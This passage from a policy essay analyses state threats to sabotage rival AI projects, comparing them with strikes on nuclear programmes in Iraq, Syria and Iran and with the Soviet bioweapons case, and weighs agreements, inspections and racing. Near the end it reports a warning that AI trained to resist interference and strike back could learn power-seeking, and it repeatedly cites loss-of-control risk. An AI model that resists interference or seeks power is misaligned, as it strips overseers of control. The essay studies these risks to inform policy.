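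Deterring theft could also unintentionally make sabotage more likely. Delaney thinks China may see no need to attack as long as it can stay close behind the United States, partly by stealing models. If threats of retaliation and better security stopped the theft, China would have more reason to fear falling permanently behind, and sabotage would be one of the few ways left to prevent that.

The promises would also benefit states that kept their word. In the earlier example of a five-year delay, a saboteur facing an expected loss of 5 from retaliation would have to be 80% sure that a suspected project was real before attacking, rather than 70%. A compliant state would then be less likely to be attacked by mistake, which would make the agreement more valuable to it.

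Gekker and colleagues recognise some of the risks. They want responses to be proportionate and warn that publicly naming AI systems as strategic assets could show rivals how valuable and vulnerable those systems are. They also expect attribution to be difficult, because the government can often identify an attacker but not prove it in public.

Other proposals would make sabotage both harder and riskier for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney describe one in which the United States commits to massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides the state of its AI development. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would keep open the possibility of an American victory. Mazarr prefers that rival states pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, and back the pledge with dispersed, protected sites and the ability to retaliate. Frelinger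 and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI ecosystem, and say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making first strikes the normal way to keep order. His proposal makes sense if preventive attacks are a greater danger than an unstopped bid for superintelligence. Otherwise, it would protect the projects that rivals most need to stop.

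Governments could promise to retaliate for attacks on AI projects, except when the project had broken an agreement. They would need a shared way to decide which projects were in breach, since a state under attack would always claim that its own was innocent. Without one, a state that sabotaged a project would have to expect retaliation even if the project had broken the agreement.

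## What sabotage did to earlier weapons programmes

A state that loses part of a weapons programme to sabotage may abandon the programme, or rebuild it openly or in secret. Most evidence about which it will choose comes from nuclear programmes, which rival states have bombed, infiltrated and negotiated over since the 1940s.

### Attacks on nuclear facilities since 1942

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes a dataset of every known case since 1941 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The two political scientists examined 16 of the attacks, from a raid in 1942 to Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007, to see whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb.

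They found that peacetime attacks caused fairly small delays, but this finding rests on very few cases, because they counted only two attacks outside a war, Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria. They found wartime attacks less effective, because attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, when some Iraqi facilities escaped American bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

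The most effective attacks came long before the target was close to having a weapon. Such early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law, because the threat is still remote. In the strike model, AI presents a similar problem, because attacks on chip production do the most damage before anyone can show that a project is dangerous.

Repeated attacks on one essential site could achieve more. Germany's wartime nuclear research depended on heavy water from a single plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942, and an air raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months. In 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry that Germany was using to move the heavy water out. But the Allies had local helpers, and they were already at war with Germany, so further attacks added little risk of escalation.

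### Iraq after the Osirak strike

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that was not yet running. Saddam Hussein had called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb, but the reactor was under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

The length of the delay depends on what Iraq could have done with the reactor. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made with it. The highest comes from Jeremy Tamsett, who wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of the strike. The last column of the table shows how long Iraq would have needed to make five kilograms. That is enough for one bomb if the design is sophisticated, and Iraq may not have been able to build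 such a design.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to collect 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

Reiter doubts that Iraq could have collected even the lower amounts. To divert enough for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times in front of French technicians who reported daily. France could then have cut off the fuel.

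The strike changed how Iraq pursued the bomb. Saddam freed his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret programme. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar advised staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Iraq stayed in so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins.

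*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources and finds that the strike on Osirak triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. If Reiter is right, the strike enlarged and hid an existing effort instead of creating one.

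Supporters of the strike on Iraq's reactor point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which caused problems it never solved. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), also called the strike a significant setback, but said it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* disputes this for Iraq, where inspectors after the Gulf War were surprised by how large the programme was and how close it had come to a bomb.

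Richard Betts, a specialist in military strategy, goes further in *The Osirak Fallacy* and finds no evidence that the strike delayed Iraq at all. Reiter replies to Tamsett that Iraq had not yet solved several weapon design problems by 1991 and would have had to solve them with or without the reactor.

The strike probably did delay Iraq's programme, but the delay mattered largely because Saddam later invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, after which inspectors with far stronger powers dismantled the programme. Jafar had estimated in 1990, before the invasion, that Iraq would have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Israel could not have planned on the invasion or its aftermath in 1981. If Saddam had waited a few years before invading, the same strike might now be the standard example of sabotage that produced the weapon it was meant to prevent. The political scientist Scott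 Silverstone calls this kind of result the preventive war paradox, which Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains as a military success that makes the attacker less secure in the long run.

### Syria in 2007

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Syria was building it in secret with North Korean help and had not started it up. Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more, and denied that the building had been a reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor.

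Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute the attack's success to the concentration of the facilities in one place. Syria had also relied on foreign help that it could not easily replace. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding costs too much.

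Secrecy may also have helped. Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018, so Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid retaliating without publicly accepting a defeat. Delaney relies on the same idea in suggesting that an American president could back down more easily after covert sabotage than after a missile strike.

Israel's attack on Syria's hidden project is the best historical case for deterrence by denial, since Israel found the project in time and stopped it with one strike. It is less certain that Syria would have held back indefinitely, because civil war broke out in 2011 and the government soon lost control of the area around the site.

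### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2015 agreement

Iran's rivals have tried most of the methods on MAIM's ladder over more than 15 years. Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges, and outsiders could estimate the damage because IAEA inspectors were counting the machines.

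American officials told reporters that the worm had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Some analysts thought the delay was shorter, because Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges within about a year and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. By 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack.

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, about 13 times as many as Stuxnet had put out of use, and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. It also accepted much closer inspection, so inspectors could confirm that the centrifuges stayed out of use. The time Iran would have needed to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

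This counts against the claim in *Diplomacy Has Never Prevented Nuclear Proliferation* (Navon, 2025) that only force or the threat of it has stopped states from going nuclear. Navon could reply that Iran signed under the threat of an Israeli or American attack. Sanctions also put pressure on Iran, and sabotage may have given the sanctions more time to work. We can't tell from the agreement which of these pressures mattered most, but it shows that sabotage and a threat of force don't always prevent a settlement.

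The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In April 2021, an explosion that Iran blamed on Israel cut the power at Natanz. Within days, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and much closer to the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. By then it had years of experience with centrifuges, and destroying machines could not remove that knowledge.

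### The strikes of June 2025 and the loss of inspections

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought such an attack fairly unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged missile strikes. Fuhrmann and Kreps also warned that an attack would not work well, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had enough experts to rebuild.

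A preliminary American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check either estimate, because Iran stopped giving inspectors access to the damaged sites.

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that this figure dates from 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. The IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that it could not establish how much Iran still had or where it was.

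One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing stopped them. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or condition, though diplomats suspected it was in tunnels that the attackers had bombed.

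The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first strikes. The second war has not restored inspectors' access either. In June, the IAEA's board demanded entry to the sites and an account of the uranium but did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). In September, Tehran answered that normal inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

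Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board in November that the agency had been unable to keep track of Iran's uranium for about 18 months, according to *غروسي*, a report in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Inspectors were visiting only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo in 2025 on safe access to the bombed sites, but Iran now wants a wider political settlement first. Grossi argues that inspections could resume step by step while the political talks continue.

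Iran gives two reasons for refusing inspections. Mehr News Agency's *غروسي يتخذ موقفًا ضد إيران من جديد* reports Iran's view that talks on inspections can't resume while the American president keeps threatening to attack nuclear sites. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also said the request to inspect damaged sites was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. An honest inspection report would tell an attacker what it had missed, though this objection is also convenient for a government with something to hide. Any state that had just lost a data centre to an attack would have the same worry about inspections.

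In 1980, Iraq similarly kept inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid did minor damage to Osirak, saying the building was unsafe. The strikes on Iran caused a much longer gap in inspections. In the simple model of cheating, attacking therefore lowers *d*, the chance of detecting the next violation. The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, including some that inspectors had been collecting before the attacks.

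By November 2026, Iran had lost much of its known ability to enrich uranium, but its rivals could not tell how much it retained. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its uranium, though that is not evidence that it did. The campaign has also become expensive. Iran wants sanctions lifted and its frozen assets returned before it ends the war and reopens the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route.

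### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a large state can cheat when its rivals have no way to check, though sabotage played no part in it. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or possessing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that publicly made medicines and vaccines while secretly working on weapons. At its height, the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

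In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it.

The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. A hidden programme with a constant 5% chance of discovery each year has about an even chance of lasting that long. One case can't establish a rate, but the 30% used in the earlier examples looks high for a project inside a closed country with a civilian cover story. AI data centres need far more power than biological laboratories,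 so satellites should find the largest ones sooner. A small site or a secret project inside a declared data centre would be more like the hidden biological programme.

Britain and the United States responded to the discovery by pressing Mikhail Gorbachev in private rather than attacking, and the two sides began visiting each other's facilities in 1991. The following year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end, although outsiders never gained access to some of the military laboratories. In at least one respect, the Soviet case is more relevant to a secret Chinese or American AI project than Iraq's or Syria's, because the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons.

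Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the United States was cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but the treaty had no inspections, so Soviet officials had no good way to confirm it. In the model of cheating, such suspicion lowers *S*, the value of keeping the agreement.

### Most targets were weaker than their attackers

Governments mostly attacked nuclear programmes when they thought they could avoid serious retaliation. In Fuhrmann's cases, nearly all the states attacked had no nuclear weapons. The exception was Israel, at which Iraq fired Scud missiles in 1991, but they landed far from the Israeli reactor.

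Governments often considered attacking stronger targets and decided against it. Some American officials called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China could have struck back with nuclear weapons. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off. In 1994, the United States prepared for a possible attack on North Korea but negotiated instead. China, Pakistan and North Korea all have nuclear weapons today, so counting only the strikes that governments carried out misses some of the most important failures of deterrence.

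In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps studied cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not generally deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. How threatening they thought the other state would be with a bomb mattered more. But Fuhrmann's case histories suggest that the likely consequences of an attack did restrain the United States over China and North Korea, and that fear of condemnation helped to restrain India.

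Both findings could be true. Governments that feel threatened enough seem willing to accept severe consequences, but few of the states in the data could have destroyed the attacker. For AI, the statistical finding supports the claim by MAIM's proponents that states would have a motive to attack, since a rival's attempt to build superintelligence could look at least as threatening as a first bomb. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would attack the United States, or the reverse.

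### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often object that AI is a general-purpose technology based on software, whereas a nuclear weapon is a single kind of weapon. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, because we also learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

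An attack on AI chips is harder to justify because the chips also do ordinary commercial work. Uranium enriched to 60% has almost no civilian purpose, so inspectors who found it in Iran had good reason for alarm. Finding AI chips proves much less. Osirak and Bushehr were also officially civilian facilities, but a country can manage without a research reactor much more easily than without its data centres.

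Algorithmic progress has no close nuclear equivalent. Better designs can reduce the plutonium in a bomb somewhat, but physics sets a minimum of several kilograms. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium, if it survived, could make about as many bombs in November 2026 as in June 2025. Over the same 17 months, a hidden cluster of chips would become nearly five times as useful if the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year. A delay in finding hidden chips is therefore worse than the same delay in finding hidden uranium.

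Another difference is that AI models can be copied. Hatz notes that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct parallel in nuclear weapons. An AI developer could also restore its model from a backup, which Iraq could not do with the Osirak reactor after Israel destroyed it.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a closer parallel, at least for China. France refused to rebuild Osirak after the 1981 strike, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count such refusals among the indirect benefits of an attack. Chip suppliers could likewise tighten their controls after an attack on a Chinese project, making the lost chips even harder to replace.

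The effect of sabotage probably depends most on the target's technical skill. International Security's policy brief hypothesises that attacks are most likely to discourage states at an early stage of nuclear development, have mixed results for those in the middle, and may speed up the programmes of states that have mastered the technology. Syria, Iraq and Iran roughly fit this pattern, but three cases can't confirm it, and Iran's is unfinished. The United States and China already have the researchers, companies and much of the infrastructure for frontier AI, so both would fall at the advanced end, where sabotage would be least likely to discourage them if the hypothesis holds.

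## Agreement, waiting or racing under a standing threat

The United States and China could both rebuild an AI project after an attack, so a threat of sabotage would not force either to give up. A threatened government could negotiate limits that both sides can check, hold back for now and prepare to resume later, try to finish before its rival acts, or combine these approaches. In November 2026, President Trump announced that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said the same day that he wanted American companies to sell China only older chips.

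### Using the threat to win an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja present deterrence as a route to cooperation. They argue that governments won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. A state that fears an attack on its data centres can benefit from showing its rival that the centres are harmless.

At first, each side would rely on its own spies and means of sabotage, and would tell the other what it would not tolerate. Later, the two sides could add checks on where chips are and use AI to help inspect data centres. Once each side could detect and stop violations, an agreement would depend much less on trust. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja consider the forms with verification and enforcement more stable.

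Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They add that many of the dangers critics blame on MAIM, such as an attack based on poor intelligence, come from the pursuit of superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

That reply works best if governments already see a rival's project as a threat to their survival. If they don't, a public doctrine of sabotage could alarm them sooner. Hendrycks and Khoja think security agencies understand the stakes, and point out that these agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. But agencies do this against many targets, so their preparations are weak evidence of whether leaders would attack an AI project.

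Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. Its rivals could reserve their most severe threats for the most dangerous methods, such as an intelligence recursion, to push it towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions and could justify stronger action.

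Hardening data centres is weak evidence that a state is making a bid for superintelligence, because owners of ordinary data centres also have reasons to protect them. Suppose 90% of states making a bid would harden their sites, and 40% of other states would too. If one state in ten is making a bid, seeing a state harden its sites raises the chance that it is making one from 10% to only 20%.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also favours enforceable agreements but is less confident about threats of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could slow AI for a while, which might be worthwhile if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage looked imminent. But they worry that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A government that doesn't think its rivals fear superintelligence won't expect them to attack, and may cross a line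 that everyone else thought was obvious. They also note that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an AI agreement. Economic sanctions are the familiar option, but a state might accept severe sanctions to gain a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show what enforcement has to achieve. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the state that holds back gets 0. They give the lone racer 3, rather than the 4 that supporters of racing would give, because they doubt that winning would bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

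With these payoffs, though, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains 1 by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint also relies on the claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

A threat of sabotage could change the payoffs themselves. If it lowered the payoff from racing alone to 2, a state would do better to hold back as long as it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to race. Suppose the threat also protected the state that held back, so that it got 1.5 instead of 0 when its rival raced. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. (This assumes that each state still gets 1 if both race.)

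### From a threat to shared control of compute

In MIRI's research agenda, Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, Threat of Sabotage, AI develops slowly because each country expects the others to interfere if it moves too fast. The other three are an American government project to take control of AI worldwide, light regulation much like today's, and an international halt. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risks.

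| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harm to political order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by researchers who favour a halt and assume that governments could carry it out. The ratings still show why someone who expects superintelligence to escape human control might prefer mutual threats to a national race. Threats slow development and need little cooperation. But Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under both threats and a race, so they look for ways to move from threats to an agreement.

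They suggest studying believable promises of non-aggression and ways of sharing AI's benefits. Such promises would reduce a state's fear of what its rival might do with better AI. Sharing the benefits would give each state more to lose by cheating.

Barnett and Scher's preferred alternative is an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means for governments to stop dangerous AI development together. Many states would have to monitor and restrict the use of specialised chips. Barnett and Scher argue that governments could build this system before agreeing that a halt was necessary, because the same controls would help against terrorism and other threats. If governments later chose to halt, development would resume only when researchers had good reason to think it was safe, which could take decades.

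Shared control would make enforcement look less like one rival attacking another. A decision by twenty countries to cut off a state's supply of chips is easier to defend than an American missile strike, and it spreads the risk of retaliation. However, each country might leave the burden of enforcement to the others. The system would also need both the United States and China, since either could build superintelligence outside it. Neither has agreed to put its chips under international control. Barnett and Scher accept that an Off Switch would be difficult to build.

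### Inspections that show a rival what to attack

Any agreement of this kind depends on inspections, and inspections can help an attacker. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so much that it endangers its own security. Sometimes no level of inspection achieves both, and the two sides keep arming even though a deal would save them money. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars and the Cold War.

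An inspector who wants to confirm that a country is not training a forbidden system needs to know where it keeps its chips and how it uses them. A military planner would want much the same information. Regular visits could also reveal how a site gets its power, who works there and how well guarded it is. If the two countries later fell out, the rival would still have this information, although the inspected country could move some of the chips.

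The expected harm from this exposure depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose that inspections would make an attack 60 units more harmful, on the same scale as the earlier model of cheating, in which an agreement is worth 60. If the chance of an attack is 5%, exposure lowers the agreement's value to the inspected state by 3, to 57. If the chance is 50%, exposure lowers it by 30, to 30. In that model, a state needs about a 32% chance of success to make cheating worthwhile when the agreement is worth 57, but only 22% when it is worth 30. Its chance of success was 27%, so it keeps the agreement in the first case and cheats in the second. In the second case, it would cheat even if inspections raised the chance of detection from 90% to 95%, because the hidden project would still have a 23% chance of success, just above the 22% needed.

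A standing threat of sabotage gives a state reasons both to offer inspections and to refuse them. As an attack seems more likely, the state wants more to prove its innocence, but letting inspectors in also becomes more dangerous. Iran cited this danger as its reason for keeping inspectors away from the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed.

MAIM's defenders could answer that projects are meant to be exposed, because the threat works only while they remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other". If both sides accept that, an inspection that reveals a weak point does not undermine the arrangement. But the same data centres serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, and a state willing to risk losing a superintelligence project may not be willing to put those institutions at risk too.

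The exposure would also be unequal. In the strike model, the United States could attack Chinese compute much more easily than China could attack American compute. A list of every large Chinese cluster would therefore be more useful to American planners than the equivalent American list to China. If AI Frontiers is right about weak security at American laboratories, China already has better access to them, so it would also learn less that was new. A fair exchange might require China to reveal less than the United States, or the United States to give something else in return, and it would be hard to win support for either in Washington.

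Inspectors could limit what a rival learns by using equipment that reports only whether a site has broken the rules. This helps to hide what a data centre is doing, but not where it is. Satellites already show the location of the largest sites, so a state loses little by declaring those. It has the most reason to keep smaller sites secret, since a rival might never have found them, but it could also hide a project at those sites.

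### Waiting for a better moment

A state biding its time could accept talks while storing chips, funding research into more efficient methods and building protected data centres for ordinary government work. An agreement that banned only large training runs would allow all of this.

Suppose a state stores 10,000 chips a year for five years. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by a factor of three each year, its 50,000 chips could then do the work of about 12 million chips using today's methods. If the yearly factor were only about 1.5, as Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments suggest, they would match about 380,000. The stored chips would also age. A state that could rely on buying new chips later would do better to save the money, but one that expected its rival to cut off its supply would have reason to stockpile early.

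Waiting has drawbacks. The state gives up whatever it could have gained by developing AI now, and its rival may get better at finding hidden projects. Its own leaders may also change, or come to value the agreement. In the earlier example of rising sabotage costs, restraint was the best choice at first, but a hidden project's chance of success later rose to 60%. The rival would then have to raise the agreement's value from 60 to about 87, or the penalty for cheating from 20 to 60, to keep the state in the agreement.

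Nobody can publicly recommend secret waiting to a government without warning its rival, but open waiting has many supporters. Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to last for some years while states build something more reliable, and the halt Barnett and Scher propose would end once researchers knew how to proceed safely. Like secret waiting, these plans expect development to resume, so a rival's concern is whether a state hides its preparations and decides for itself when to start again.

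An agreement could make secret waiting harder by limiting stocks of chips as well as training runs, and by setting out in advance how the parties would decide to resume. A state that refused such terms might still be honest, but its rival would have more reason to fear the state's stockpile. If sabotage was going to get harder, the rival might attack while it still could.

It is hard to tell whether Chinese leaders plan to wait and then break an agreement. Outsiders know less about China's large clusters than about American ones. CSIS expects China to centralise its compute, but it infers this from China's shortage of chips. The forecast is not evidence of a plan to break an agreement, and a government that wanted only competitive AI companies might also concentrate its chips because they are scarce.

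Chip purchases are ambiguous too. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under an American licence, have fallen sharply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is trying to build its own chip industry and is probably many years behind. A state preparing for a later bid would want its own supply, but so would any state whose rival kept tightening export controls. Passing up the best chips it could legally buy would be odd if China were mainly trying to stockpile them, although it might be getting others through smugglers.

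The United States could also be waiting. It has talked to China about AI risks while restricting China's access to chips, a combination that would suit a government that expected its lead to grow. China might expect better algorithms and domestic chips to make it less dependent on American suppliers. If each side expects its position to improve, both may be willing to keep talking but reluctant to accept lasting limits.

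### The case for racing

Supporters of racing assume that somebody will build an AI system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* breaks their case into four assumptions: such a system is feasible soon, controlling it alone would bring a decisive advantage, it matters a great deal who gets that advantage, and a rival is already racing or probably will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

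Some supporters of racing accept that the technology is dangerous but think racing could still help with safety. Researchers may learn more about controlling advanced systems by studying the most capable ones, and those systems may eventually do some of the research. A wide lead could also give a country time to be careful. With a two-year lead, it could stop for 18 months to test a system and still finish first, but with a three-month lead it could hardly stop at all.

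The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this argument some support, because a leader almost certain to win does best to pause. But the follower keeps racing, and under a threat of sabotage it may also see the widening gap as the reason to attack. A leader that wanted to use its lead for safety would have to convince its rival of that before the lead became decisive, when the rival has least reason to believe it.

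A national project would also have to meet several challenges. Barnett and Scher list seven, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and preventing the project's own leaders from seizing power. If a project had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it would have only about a 21% chance of meeting all seven. The chances are surely related, so this is only an illustration. But a project can't make up for losing control of its AI by doing well on the other challenges.

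Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the four assumptions also undermine each other. A rapid intelligence explosion could give one state a huge lead, but it would also make that state more likely to lose control of its AI, and then it would have no decisive advantage. They also dispute that a race was under way when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers moved between countries and laboratories, and developers released many of their best models. They cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good public evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. A government that races because it thinks its rival is racing could therefore start a race.

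Their evidence is more than a year old and might not reflect a secret state project. But it is a good reason to be careful with the fourth assumption, which a government can easily make true by acting on it.

### How a threat can speed up a race

A threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage a state from racing, but it can also change how the state organises its AI development. A government that expects attacks would want to spread its chips over more sites and protect them better. It might put the military in charge of security, and then of the development itself. It would probably restrict what researchers could publish and whom they could talk to.

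Each of these precautions makes the project harder to sabotage and harder for its rival to observe. It also makes the project look more like a bid for dominance. The rival then has to choose between attacking soon and starting a similar project of its own. The threat itself would gradually eliminate Barnett and Scher's condition for its stability, that states can see and disrupt each other's work.

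Under military control, a project's managers might also accept more risk because, unlike a commercial developer, they would have no customers to lose by spending everything on one dangerous system, and fewer outsiders would check their work. But a government might be able to stop its own project more easily than it could stop several private companies, and it could negotiate directly with its rival about the project. Whether military control leads to racing therefore depends a lot on what the government wants when it takes over.

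*Against racing to AGI* also warns that states developing AI under a threat might train it to watch their rivals, resist interference and strike back. Such training could reward power-seeking, one of the traits safety researchers most want to avoid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much this would add to the risk, since states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway.

### What time bought by force is worth

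Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a threat of sabotage could leave more time for safety research, and for laws and institutions to adapt, even if it didn't stop superintelligence forever. But time gained by actually attacking would be of little use for making AI safe, according to the strike model paper.

If both states slow down because each believes the other's threat, their laboratories keep their chips and researchers and can go on exchanging results. In the strike model, by contrast, a defender that has been attacked gives its surviving chips to one project and tries to catch up. Its government would have little patience for long tests, and the attacker would have to prepare for retaliation.

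Safety research also needs chips. If an attack cut a laboratory's compute by 90% for three years, and the laboratory kept devoting the same share of its compute to safety, its safety research would get less compute in those three years than it previously got in four months. Mathematical work and research on how institutions should respond would suffer less, but researchers on the two sides would find it harder to work together while their governments were close to war.

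Time gained by an attack could still be valuable if it gave politicians a chance to reach a settlement. Fear after a first exchange of attacks might persuade two governments to accept inspections they had refused, or it might convince them that the other side could never be trusted. An attack would be easier to justify on safety grounds if the attacker had an agreement ready to offer and had stopped its own project before asking its rival to stop.

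### American and Chinese talks in 2026

By late 2026, the US and Chinese governments were holding talks about AI, mainly about accidents and military use. In September they held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it.

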